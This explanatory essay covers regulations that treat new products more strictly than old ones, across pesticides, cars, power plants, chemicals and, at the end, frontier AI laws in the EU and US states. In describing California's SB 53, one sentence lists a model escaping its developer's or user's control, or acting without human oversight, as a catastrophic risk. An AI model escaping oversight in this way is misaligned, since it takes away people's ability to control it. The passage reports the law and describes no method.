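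A product can have a small market share and a high displacement rate. If growers spray a new fungicide on 5 percent of the apple crop and it fully replaces captan there, its displacement rate is 1, though its total benefit is small. A small share also limits the harm a regulator can do by refusing such products, because many of them would have sold poorly anyway.

Farmers also take time to switch. Osteen reported that corn growers took 25 years to fully adopt herbicides, while cotton growers took up pyrethroid insecticides in less than five, as replacements for older chemicals. The switch is much faster in electricity. According to Regulation's *Redistributing Risk* (1985), when a new power station starts up, it displaces the power, and with it the risk, that older stations were producing.

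Because fungi can become resistant, some newer fungicides stay effective for long only if farmers keep spraying older ones too. Many of the newer compounds move through the plant and attack the fungus at one specific point, so a fungus can adapt to them fairly easily. The older ones mostly stay on the plant's surface, and few had faced serious resistance after decades of use. Pesticide companies and universities were developing programmes to protect the newer compounds by mixing or rotating them with older ones. The compounds they sought to protect included metalaxyl, which caused no tumours, and benomyl.

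Blocking a new fungicide can lower total risk if growers would mix it with the old one instead of switching completely. Suppose the old fungicide has a risk of 10 units and the new one has a risk of 2, so the break-even displacement rate is 0.2. If growers would replace the old one entirely, blocking the new one raises total risk by 8. If they would mix the new one with half the usual amount of the old, blocking it raises total risk by 3. But if they would still need nine tenths of the usual amount, the new fungicide removes 1 unit of the old one's risk and adds 2 of its own, so blocking it lowers total risk by 1. In that case, the mixture would give growers better disease control, which may be worth having, but it wouldn't make consumers safer from cancer.

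The same dependence gives regulators a reason to leave the old fungicides alone. Without them, growers would have to rely on the newer ones, which might then stop working.

### Removing one old product at a time

The same arithmetic applies when a regulator takes an old product off the market and users switch to another one already on sale. About 90 percent of the fungicide used in American agriculture caused tumours in animals, and many of these fungicides were substitutes for each other. In the National Academies Press chapter that compared the four hypothetical rules, the committee estimated what would happen if the EPA revoked the tolerances for one of these fungicides and farmers switched to the most likely replacements. It still assumed that residues were at the legal limit, but accounted for the share of each crop that farmers treated.

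Benomyl mattered most because it was the first old fungicide for which the EPA had complete data, so it would be the first the agency had to decide on under the clause. If apple growers stopped using benomyl without replacing it, the estimated risk from apple fungicides would fall by about 5 percent. If they treated half of those acres with captan and half with mancozeb, the risk would rise by more than 26 percent. These figures imply that the replacements carried about six and a half times benomyl's estimated risk per acre. On peanuts, switching from benomyl to chlorothalonil would raise the estimated fungicide risk by nearly 15 percent.

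These comparisons probably overstate the replacements' relative risk. The committee found that old fungicide tolerances were far above actual residues, but benomyl and some uses of the EBDCs were exceptions, so captan's estimate is likely to be more inflated than benomyl's. The exaggeration would have to be large to cancel a sixfold gap, but the 26 percent figure shouldn't be read as a prediction.

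Removing the EBDCs could raise or lower the estimated fungicide risk. On tomatoes, the risk would rise by almost 50 percent if growers split the acres between captafol and chlorothalonil. On potatoes, it would fall by 62 percent if chlorothalonil replaced the EBDCs entirely. On apples, it would fall by about 7 to 33 percent, depending on the replacement. The committee concluded that acting on one fungicide at a time, under the Delaney Clause or any other standard, would not reduce risk by much and might raise it. It thought the clause could make this problem worse if the EPA revoked tolerances in the order the data arrived.

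This is ordinary substitution between existing products, which can happen under any rule that removes one of them. It differs from the entrenchment seen with hops because no new product is being kept out. *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (Sunstein, 1996) gives the example of asbestos bans, which may lead companies to use more dangerous substitutes. Entrenchment comes from an uneven rule, so it would disappear if the regulator held old and new products to the same standard at the same time. Substitution could still happen, because a regulator that applied identical rules to benomyl and captan could still act on benomyl first.

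Delay can also do harm where there is no older product to entrench. If a regulator takes years to license a drug for a disease that nothing else treats, patients go without treatment, but they don't take a riskier drug instead. Slow approval causes entrenchment only when people use something worse while they wait. The committee's stalled application involves both harms, since growers go without a useful new pesticide and consumers go on eating the residues of two old ones.

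### Whether a strict ban leads to safer products

A defender of the Delaney Clause could accept all of this and still say that the argument ignores the long run. If companies know that the EPA will never approve an oncogen, they have a reason to look for pesticides that don't cause tumours, and consumers may end up better off than if the EPA had approved a weak oncogen.

Waiting for a safer product can't justify blocking fosetyl Al on hops. Even a perfectly safe successor would remove only the remaining risk of 1 in 100 million. The committee estimated that a pesticide takes nine or ten years to get from discovery to registration, and ten more years of using the EBDCs would add a risk of at least 1 in 1 million, over 100 times as much.

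The case for refusing a new product is stronger when it is only half as risky as the old one. If refusing it brings a harmless product to market ten years later, people spend 10 years at the full old risk and 60 at none, or about 14 percent of the old lifetime risk. If approving it means that nobody ever develops the harmless one, people face half the old risk for life, so refusal is clearly better. But if the harmless product would arrive in ten years either way, approval is better because it halves the risk during the wait. The right choice therefore depends on whether the ban changes what companies develop.

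The committee couldn't answer that. It found no studies of how rules on carcinogens affect pesticide research, and there had been few changes in those rules to learn from. It turned to four studies of pesticide regulation in general, which mostly concerned cost and delay:

- The Council on Agricultural Science and Technology found that between 1968 and 1978 companies moved research money from discovering and field-testing chemicals to registering them and testing their environmental effects.
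- The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that total research spending kept rising after Congress tightened FIFRA in 1972, but the extra money didn't produce more registrations.
- Hatch, in a doctoral thesis, estimated that a 10 percent longer delay before registration cut the number of products registered by 7 to 9 percent. The 1978 changes to FIFRA had no apparent effect on the number of products per research dollar.
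- Grabowski and Viscusi found that the effective patent life of a pesticide fell from 15 years in the early and middle 1970s to 12 years in the period from 1977 to 1982.

These studies give some support to the claim that slow approval means fewer new products, but little evidence on whether the products that do appear are safer. The committee also cited Grabowski and Vernon's study of the drug industry, in which stricter rules led companies to innovate only in how they complied, such as by improving equipment for detecting residues. The committee took this as a sign that the clause might not lead companies to develop pest control that causes no tumours, but one finding about drug companies is weak evidence for that.

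The committee also questioned the research directors of 20 pesticide companies for the National Academies' *Survey of Pesticide R&D Directors*. It asked them to imagine a new product that clearly caused tumours in animals and left residues in processed food. Most thought it had practically no chance of approval under the clause, and most thought it would have at least an even chance without it. They generally agreed that the clause added one to two years to the time between discovery and registration.

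Only four companies said without qualification that they would give up on the tolerance if the EPA could cite the clause against one of their products. All but two said they would look for ways of using the product that left no residue on the crop. They expected this to take about two years and cost between $200,000 and $500,000 in direct testing. If the answers are accurate, the clause pressed companies to make pesticide use safer, though mostly by changing how farmers applied chemicals the companies had already found. The permethrin label for corn and soybeans had come about in much the same way.

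Most directors expected no change in their discovery work if Congress replaced the clause with a fixed risk limit or a weighing of risks and benefits, and a few expected an increase. This is some evidence that the clause wasn't driving the search for new chemicals, but the question covered only the total amount of research. A company could spend the same amount under either law and look for different chemicals.

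Most directors also said that extending the clause to raw foods would reduce discovery work, and those who gave figures estimated a drop of 35 to 100 percent. This is the least trustworthy of their answers, because the committee warned that the directors wanted to sell their products and might be trying to limit regulation.

The products companies were making do little to settle the question. Fewer of the new fungicides caused tumours, and those that did tended to be weaker carcinogens. The clause may have caused this, but so may better testing, which would have led companies to drop the worst candidates under any rule. Two new classes of herbicide had caused no tumours in tests and worked at low doses, but the committee attributed this progress to the size of the herbicide market, which was about ten times that of fungicides.

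Market size also explains why the fourth condition varies by type of pesticide. The committee rated the supply of alternatives that caused no tumours as good for herbicides, fair for insecticides and poor for fungicides. A regulator who refused a weakly oncogenic herbicide could expect one that caused no tumours to replace the old ones before long. Old fungicides were likely to remain in use for years, so refusing a safer one would do more harm.

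Companies may respond more to the removal of old products than to the blocking of new ones. Fungicides made up about 7 percent of pesticide sales but received 14 percent of research spending, and the committee thought companies might be expecting cancellations that would open up the market. Cancelling an old product creates customers for a safer one, whereas a rule that applies only to new products lets the old ones keep their customers. But companies fund research from their own sales, and the committee warned that sudden cancellations could reduce the money available for finding replacements.

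### Huber, Sunstein and the case for stricter rules on new risks

Pesticides were one example of a wider pattern that Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, had described four years before the committee reported. He called it the old-new division. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) explains it briefly for a general audience.

Huber's explanation was that American law regulated old and new risks by different procedures. For old risks, an agency usually had to set a standard, which meant gathering evidence of harm and defending it in court. For new ones, it could screen, barring a product's sale until the seller had shown it was safe. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to limit workers' exposure to benzene, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the agency had to demonstrate a significant risk. The FDA, by contrast, could refuse a new food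 additive because the applicant hadn't proved it safe. A product with a moderate or uncertain risk would therefore tend to stay on the market if it was old and be kept off if it was new.

Screening also puts the costs of testing and delay on the applicant. Huber pointed out that if tests cost $20 million and a pesticide would earn only $19 million, the company will never submit it, however safe it is. Under standard setting, delay benefits the company, which goes on selling until the agency acts.

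He argued that regulators treated new products as additions to the world's risks when most of them were substitutes for something else. The FDA could not lawfully approve the sweetener aspartame just because it was safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept legal by a special act. The agency also banned a type of plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink, and it could not compare this risk with that of glass bottles, which had exploded and injured tens of thousands of people a year. The bottle case also shows why the risks in the inequality should include every kind of harm, since counting only cancer would make glass look like the safe choice.

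Huber overstated the case when he wrote that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. He gave no figures, and the committee's evidence on pesticides is mixed, since amitraz and permethrin both looked riskier than some of the older insecticides they would have competed with. Elsewhere in the same article he wrote, more accurately, that the effect of a ban depends entirely on which products remain in use.

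Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, took up the idea in "Paradoxes of the Regulatory State" (1990), an article about regulations that defeat their own purposes. One of his paradoxes was that strict regulation of new risks can increase total risk. He added that such rules can make old risks more common and longer-lasting than they would have been with no rule, because they make the alternatives expensive or illegal.

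The main counterargument is that new risks deserve stricter treatment because they are cheaper to prevent. No factory or farmer yet depends on a product that isn't on sale, whereas removing an old product means closing plants and changing habits. Huber thought this belief was the chief reason Congress wrote the laws as it did, but he called it "plainly wrong" because it ignores what people lose when a useful product never arrives. They rarely know what they have lost, so they don't complain to Congress.

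The reply is stronger than Huber allowed. He was right that keeping a product out has drawbacks, but they will often be smaller than the drawbacks of removing a product later. The pesticide case partly supports the reply, because the EPA's record of leaving old tolerances alone suggests that any product it approved by mistake would have been hard to remove. It makes sense to be more careful with decisions that are hard to reverse.

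How much extra caution a new product deserves depends on how uncertain its risk is and how far the estimate falls below the old product's. If there is a 1 percent chance that fosetyl Al is 1,000 times as dangerous as the EPA estimated, its expected risk rises about elevenfold, to 11 in 100 million, which is still about a ninetieth of the lowest estimate for the EBDCs. For a new product thought to be half as risky as the old one, the same 1 percent chance would raise its expected risk to more than five times the old one's, and the ban would be justified. The old product's risk can be uncertain too, and for pesticides it was usually more uncertain than the new product's.

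## Stricter rules for new cars, power plants and chemicals

The pesticide committee could not measure what farmers would have used if the EPA had approved the products it refused. Cars and power stations are easier to study, because public records show when their owners scrap them. American law has held new ones to stricter standards than old ones since about 1970. Economists call this approach vintage-differentiated regulation, and it is much the same as Huber's old-new division. Most of their studies find that it delays the replacement of old equipment. There is less evidence that it raises total pollution above what it would be with no rule, and in the best-known case the estimated rise was small and lasted a few years.

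### Why a delay can happen without a rise in harm

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005), a research review by the Harvard environmental economist Robert Stavins, explains the delay in replacing old equipment with a model of a firm that runs machines. Each machine costs more to maintain every year, and the firm keeps it until the year's maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. Competition holds those earnings at the level where a new machine just pays for itself. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, firms won't buy them until earnings rise, and the higher earnings make it profitable to keep old machines longer.

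As an invented example that ignores interest, suppose a new machine costs $500 and its maintenance starts at nothing and rises by $10 a year. Firms replace machines after 10 years, when maintenance and earnings are both $100 a year. Over its life, each machine earns $1,000 and needs $500 of maintenance, which leaves enough to cover its purchase price. A rule then adds $220 of pollution controls to new machines. A new machine now breaks even only if it earns $120 a year and lasts 12 years. Once earnings reach that level, owners of the exempt old machines also keep them until year 12.

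The delay is two years however dirty the machines are. What it does to pollution depends on three emission rates:

| Old machine's yearly emissions | New machine's, without the rule | New machine's, with the rule | Extra pollution during the delay | Years of the new machine's use needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

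Without the rule, new machines in the last row would have been no cleaner than old ones, so the delay only postpones an improvement. In the first row, the rule does harm for a long time because new machines were getting cleaner anyway and the rule adds little further improvement.

The table compares the rule with having no rule. The exemption looks bad in every row if the rule is instead compared with one that also covers old machines. Studies of cars and power plants don't all use the same comparison, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

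### Cars

An owner will repair a broken-down car if the repair costs less than the gap between the car's value in running order and its scrap value. If a car would sell for $1,500 repaired and $300 as scrap, a $1,300 repair isn't worth it. When emission rules make new cars more expensive, some buyers turn to used ones and used prices rise. If the repaired car would then sell for $1,700, the same repair is worth doing, and the old car stays on the road.

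This is the Gruenspecht effect, named after the economist Howard Gruenspecht, who studied the 1981 American limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides from new cars. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht's 1982 study combined his estimates of how car sales and scrapping respond to prices with a separate estimate of what the limits cost. He calculated that the limits would cut new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 percent higher than without the limits for the first four years, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions would be lower throughout.

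After six years all three pollutants would be below the baseline, and by 1990 carbon monoxide would be 4.5 percent below it and hydrocarbons 15 percent. The study came out in 1982, so the later figures are forecasts, and even the early increases were calculated rather than measured. If these estimates are roughly right, cars emitted slightly more of two pollutants for a few years in exchange for a larger, lasting reduction.

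Gruenspecht found a worse result in a later study, from 2001. In 1990 California had required carmakers to include some zero-emission vehicles in their 1998 sales, a requirement it later dropped. He estimated that manufacturers would spread the cost over all their cars, that new car sales would fall by 2 to 3 percent, and that the extra pollution from older cars would more than cancel the gain from the zero-emission ones. The fall in sales was no bigger than the one he had estimated for the 1981 limits. But the requirement would have made the average new car only slightly cleaner, so there was little gain to offset the delay in replacing older cars.

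Fuel-economy standards, which limit the average fuel consumption of new cars, have the same problem. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated how much of the expected fuel saving is lost because people keep old cars longer. To do this, they needed to know how strongly scrapping responds to used-car prices. Simply comparing the two would mislead, because other factors, such as a rise in mechanics' wages, affect scrapping directly. So they used changes in petrol prices, which change the relative value of economical and less efficient used cars but shouldn't affect repair costs.

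Their data covered American cars up to 19 years old between 1999 and 2009, and they treated a car as scrapped when it dropped out of the registration records. A 1 percent rise in a car's resale value cut its chance of being scrapped by about 0.7 percent. About 10.3 percent of 15-year-old cars were scrapped each year. A 10 percent rise in resale value would lower that to about 9.6 percent, which is fewer than one extra surviving car in every hundred.

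Small changes like this add up over a whole fleet. In Jacobsen and van Benthem's model of American cars, 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings expected from tighter standards were lost through the used-car market. This happened partly because carmakers can meet the standards by selling fewer cars with large engines, which raises the value of used ones. The standards still reduced fuel use in the model.

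The study has a few gaps, but none looks large enough to reverse its finding. About 5 percent of the cars it counted as scrapped had gone abroad, and it left out cars 20 years or older, which were 1.6 percent of the fleet. It also didn't estimate how the standards change the total number of cars. Jacobsen and van Benthem pointed out in a public comment on a later federal fuel-economy proposal that such an estimate would require knowing how many people give up driving when cars become more expensive.

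An ageing fleet is not by itself evidence of the Gruenspecht effect. In *Scrapping Old Cars*, Dill notes that American cars last longer than they used to, and that households buying a new car are now more likely to keep the old one for a teenager or as a spare.

### Power plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited sulphur dioxide from large new boilers. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process for new power plants and for old ones that their owners substantially modify. Congress also required large new coal boilers to remove up to 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber to take the gas out of the exhaust. The removal requirement did not apply to utility boilers if construction had begun before 18 September 1978.

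The difference in cost was large. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and about $1 million to $2 million a year to run. Between 2002 and 2014, a permit for a new coal boiler took 16 months on average. In 1977, lawmakers expected the exempt boilers to close after about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running that year were still in use in 2018.

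Two early studies linked regulation to older plants but disagreed about whether this increased pollution. According to Stavins's summary, Maloney and Brady (1988) found that stricter air regulation was associated with less investment in new plants, and concluded that the delay in building them had harmed the environment. In *Differential environmental regulation*, Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) used data from 1969 to 1983 on 44 privately owned utilities and estimated that regulation had made their equipment 3.29 years older on average, an increase of 24.6 percent. But they found that older equipment did not produce significantly more sulphur dioxide, and estimated that emissions would have been 34.6 percent higher without regulation.

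Stavins suggests a reason why the expected harm did not appear. Joskow and Schmalensee had earlier found that new coal plants became more fuel-efficient through the 1960s but stopped improving in the 1970s, so keeping a plant a few years longer may not have meant burning more coal for the same electricity. This is close to the last row of the table above.

Neither study isolates the effect of treating old and new plants differently very well. Both measured the strictness of regulation by how much state air agencies spent, which reflects every air rule in the state. The 1993 study's data also end in 1983, and coal plants take so long to build that few utilities can have finished a boiler subject to the 1977 rule by then. Its results probably reflect regulation in the 1970s more than the effect of scrubbers.

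*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the 2022 draft, gives the most detailed estimate. The draft followed 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017, of which 542 retired. It compared exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review, adjusting for age, size, location, other federal programmes and each state's own sulphur rules, which the researchers had collected themselves. The 2025 paper estimated that exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year, roughly 48 days.

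Those figures imply a yearly retirement rate of 4 percent without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. If those rates held for ten years, about 66 of every 100 boilers would still be running without the exemption, and about 85 with it.

Running old plants for more hours matters as much as keeping them open for more years. Scrubbers cost money to run, so a new plant can be more expensive to operate than an old one, and a utility that wants to save money runs the old one first. Stavins cites a 1993 study by Stanton that found utilities doing this. A strict rule can therefore increase the use of an old product even after a new one has gone on sale.

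The boiler study's findings depend heavily on its adjustments. In the raw data, exempt boilers ran for fewer hours and were more likely to have retired, because they were older and smaller. The draft argues that newer boilers were also better designed, so any error left after adjusting would make the effect of exemption look too small. This is plausible but could be only partly checked. Operating hours could be compared among just the boilers that entered service between 1975 and 1988, but too few of those had retired to compare survival in the same way.

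The money estimate changed much more than the others between the draft and the published paper. The draft put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $65 billion a year, a figure for 1998, and the published paper puts it at up to $2.5 billion a year. The draft's estimates for retirement (1.5 percentage points) and operating hours (about 800 hours) were much closer to the final ones. One of the authors, Richard Revesz, had also taken a side on the exemption before the paper came out. *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016), which he co-wrote for The Regulatory Review, blamed the exemption for decades of avoidable pollution.

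The damage figure also comes from comparing exempt boilers with boilers that had to meet the rule, so it estimates the damage from the exemption compared with covering every boiler. Whether New Source Review left the air dirtier than no rule at all depends on how many new plants firms would have built without it and how clean those plants would have been. The published estimates don't establish this, but the 1993 study, which did compare regulation with no regulation, found lower emissions with regulation.

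### When a repair counts as new

An exempt plant lost its exemption if its owner made a "major modification" that increased emissions, but routine maintenance didn't count. Owners therefore had a reason to keep patching old plants and avoid improving them. According to court documents described by Bialek and colleagues, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were so worn by the late 1980s that they were often out of service. Between 1988 and 2000 the company replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

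The rule could even discourage changes that would have cut pollution. A plant that gets more electricity from each tonne of coal is cheaper to run, so its owner will probably run it more, and its projected emissions may go up. Stavins explains that this increase could trigger a review even if the upgraded plant reduced pollution across the region by replacing output from dirtier ones.

In 1999 the government began suing utilities that it said had disguised major upgrades as maintenance. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, asked whether the threat of losing an exemption made firms invest less in their old plants, and whether that made the plants dirtier or less efficient. They found that tougher enforcement reduced capital spending at the plants most at risk. In the working-paper version, they reported no discernible effect on emissions or on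 the plants' other inputs.

Enforcement may also have reduced pollution. A 2009 study by Keohane and colleagues, which the boiler paper cites, found that power plants cut their emissions when an EPA lawsuit became likely, so owners of exempt plants were evidently able to pollute less.

The Bush administration took the other approach from 2003 and let owners do more work on old plants without a review. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, agreed that this would lead to some useful modernisation. They argued that it would also prevent some modernisation that would otherwise have happened, and that an exemption without significant limits creates bad incentives and can't be justified as fairness to owners. An owner who had been putting off an upgrade for fear of review could go ahead with it, but one who was about to retire an old plant could now keep it running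 cheaply instead.

### Chemicals

The Clean Air Act also affected chemical plants. Stavins reports that Becker and Henderson (2000), who studied several industries between 1963 and 1992, found that New Source Review significantly reduced the opening of new plants. Among makers of industrial organic chemicals, exemption kept otherwise unprofitable plants in business, which slowed the improvement in air quality. But Bialek and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Levinson that found no significant relationship between exemption and the age of plants in commercial printing and paint manufacturing.

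The rules for chemicals separated old from new more sharply. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce could stay there unless the EPA showed that they posed an unreasonable risk. The agency also had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would deal with the risk, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of its ban on asbestos, partly because the ban did not meet that requirement. Companies had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, so that the agency could review it.

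This review was much lighter than pesticide registration, because the company didn't have to supply a standard set of toxicity tests. Entering the market was fairly cheap, so the law probably kept out fewer safer substitutes than the Delaney Clause did. Most of the harm from treating new and old chemicals differently probably came from leaving the old ones alone. That is a judgement based on the structure of the law, since Stavins's review has no estimate of how the act changed the use of older chemicals.

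In 2016 Congress amended the law to tighten the rules for both existing and new chemicals. The EPA must now choose existing chemicals for evaluation, judge their risk without considering cost, and restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk. It no longer has to show that a restriction is the least burdensome option. The agency must also reach a decision about each new chemical before it goes on sale. Previously, a company could start production if the review period ran out.

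The EPA's review of existing chemicals moves much more slowly than its review of new ones. By the end of 2024 the agency had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten existing chemicals it picked, including chrysotile asbestos and the solvent trichloroethylene. Several of those rules then faced legal challenges, and in 2025 the agency began to reconsider some of them. Tens of thousands of older chemicals have not been evaluated. The new-chemical review applies to every new product immediately, so for most uses the law still treats new chemicals more strictly than old ones.

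### What makes the effect large or small

Stavins expects stricter rules for new equipment to do the most damage where equipment lasts a long time. In the car data, about 14 percent of 19-year-old cars disappeared every year, so even if regulation slows scrapping a little, most old cars are gone within a decade or so. At the retirement rate implied for exempt boilers, half of them would still be running after 43 years. A chemical formula doesn't wear out, so a company can keep making a grandfathered chemical for as long as people buy it.

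Standards for new plants can also be expensive for the amount of pollution they remove. Combined heat and power plants, which use the waste heat from generating electricity, already had very low emissions when New Source Review required their owners to add further controls. Swift, in a 2000 study that Stavins cites, estimated the cost at more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed, 25 to 75 times the cost of removing a ton from existing sources. Such a requirement discourages companies from building new plants and removes very little pollution from those they do build.

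Stavins adds that the damage is greater when technology is improving quickly and when old equipment gets dirtier with age. Competition may also increase the damage. A utility whose prices the state sets can usually pass the cost of a scrubber on to its customers, but a generator selling into an open market may have to absorb it, and so has more reason to keep an exempt plant running.

Other rules can shrink the effect by covering old equipment too. The boiler draft found that exemption from New Source Review made less difference in states with strict sulphur rules of their own. In 1990 Congress also created a market in sulphur dioxide permits that covered both old and new plants, and many owners of exempt boilers switched to low-sulphur coal or installed scrubbers. Even so, the 2025 paper found that the exemption was still keeping boilers open decades after Congress granted it.

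## Which AI rules treat new models differently from released ones

The Clean Air Act exempted coal boilers based on when their construction began. The laws on frontier AI models in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois make little use of dates, and the main exception for older models ends in August 2027. But the three American laws require a company to report publicly on a model's risks only when it releases the model, so a model released before they took effect can stay in use indefinitely without a report.

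None of these four laws is a zero-tolerance rule, and none requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. If they did block new models, they would meet the first condition for entrenchment, which is that the older product escapes the rule. Whether the Delaney paradox could happen with AI is therefore a question about a kind of rule that these places have not adopted, and the comparison with pesticides is an analogy.

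### What happens when a model is dangerous

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its strictest rules for models to those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents, but may still sell it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model stays in this category even with added safeguards, and its developer must go on assessing and reducing its systemic risks.

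Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring. These bans apply to old systems as well as new ones, because the transitional rules in Article 111 keep them in force even for systems those rules otherwise exempt. But the bans prohibit uses, so a company may still sell a model that somebody could misuse in one of these ways.

The American laws are about "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes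 its developer's or user's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they find and reduce such risks. SB 53 doesn't forbid them to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use the same definition and the same general approach. California considered a tougher law, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen lists the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a covered model down completely. The shutdown requirement would have mattered most here because it concerned models already running.

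### A comparison that leaves out older models

All three state definitions of catastrophic risk exclude danger from information a model gives out if people could get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). So the laws compare a new model with sources such as libraries and websites, but not with the AI models people already use.

Suppose an older model will explain a dangerous laboratory step to anyone who asks, and no textbook does. A new model that gives the same explanation has no marginal risk on this point, meaning that it adds no risk to that of products already available. The exclusion still doesn't apply, because the only other source is an AI model. SB 53 therefore requires the developer to assess the risk and describe what it has done about it. A rule that refused any model with a catastrophic risk would keep the new model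 out, while the older one went on giving the same answer. Huber's example of aspartame and saccharin has the same structure.

The wording is sensible because, if one careless release excused every later model with the same flaw, the worst product on the market would set the standard for all the others. The exclusion also does no harm while the law only requires assessment and disclosure. Legislators would need to reconsider it if they ever used the same definition to block a model's release.

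### Europe's later deadline for older models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but Article 111(3) gives models released before then until 2 August 2027 to comply. The exemption for older models is therefore temporary. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission could not enforce the duties against anyone until 2 August 2026, so in practice older models have an advantage for one year, not two. During that year, the Commission can fine the developer of a new model for a breach that the developer of an older one still has time to correct. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

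Whether a model counts as older depends on which large pre-training run it came from, meaning the main training that gives it its general abilities. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with that run and counts anything its developer does afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. It applies the later deadline to an older model throughout its life.

In a hypothetical case, one company releases a model in June 2025, trains it much further and releases the improved version in March 2027. Another company releases an equally capable model, built from scratch, the same month. On the Commission's reading, the improved version appears to have until August 2027 to comply, while the wholly new model has to comply at once. This gives developers a weak reason to keep building on an old pre-training run, because the advantage would last only five months. The guidelines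 are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Clean Air Act, by contrast, gave owners of old power plants a reason not to improve them. A developer can improve an older model as much as it likes and keep the later deadline, so it has no reason to hold back improvements. But the later deadline can also cover a model that has become far more capable than it was in 2025.

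The Commission judges a change differently when another company makes it. The outside company becomes responsible as the developer of a model only if its modification is significant, which the Commission judges partly by how much computing the modification uses. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that if the original and the modified version both came out before August 2025, both have until August 2027 to comply, and if both came out later, both must comply at once. The harder case is an older model that an outsider significantly modifies and releases after August 2025. The modified version would seem to count as a new model and get no extra time, even though the original developer could make the same change and keep the later deadline.

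The delay could become permanent for some older models. Whether a model counts as a "systemic risk" depends on how it compares with the most advanced models, which the Commission expects to keep improving. When a developer notifies the Commission that a model has passed 10^25 operations, it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission judges this as of the time of notification. A model that led the field in 2024 might be well behind by 2027. If its developer notified the Commission late and won the argument, the model would never face the systemic-risk duties, although it would be no safer than when it was released. The developer would have to make a strong case, and the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. If the Commission itself has placed a model in the category, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

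Another exemption has no end date but is narrower. Developers of models from before August 2025 don't have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if that is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. They have to disclose and justify this in their copyright policy and in the public summary of their training data. The exemption appears to concern training data, and it doesn't excuse developers from assessing what their models can do.

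Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a developer to reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market. It is less clear whether the Commission could recall an older model before August 2027, since until then the developer would not be in breach of anything. After that date, the Commission can use this power on older and newer models alike. The EPA's record with old pesticide tolerances is a reason not to count on the Commission using it.

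### Old systems that must not change much

The clearest permanent exemption in the AI Act is for systems, the finished products that companies build around models. The Act classes some of them as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, Article 111(2) exempts it unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

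This is close to the rule for old power plants, and it could have a similar effect. Suppose a bank decides on loans using an exempt system that runs on an old model. A newer model makes fewer mistakes, but if switching to it counts as a significant change to the design, the whole system has to meet the high-risk rules, so the bank may keep the old model. Which model changes count as significant will vary from case to case, and the rules are so new that there is no evidence yet on how companies respond. If entrenchment does occur under existing AI law, this is a likely place for it. As with boilers, the cause would be the cost of compliance, since nobody would be prohibiting the new model.

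### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It has no exemption for models released earlier, and its definition of a frontier model contains no date. A large developer's published framework must apply to all its frontier models, including old ones.

By contrast, the duty to publish the law's transparency report arises only at a release. A developer must publish one by the time it releases a frontier model that is either new or substantially changed from an earlier version. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A model released in 2025 needs no report unless its developer later modifies it substantially, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. Utilities and the government went to court over a similar line between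 modified and existing power plants. With AI models, the developer draws the line first, but must then follow its published framework.

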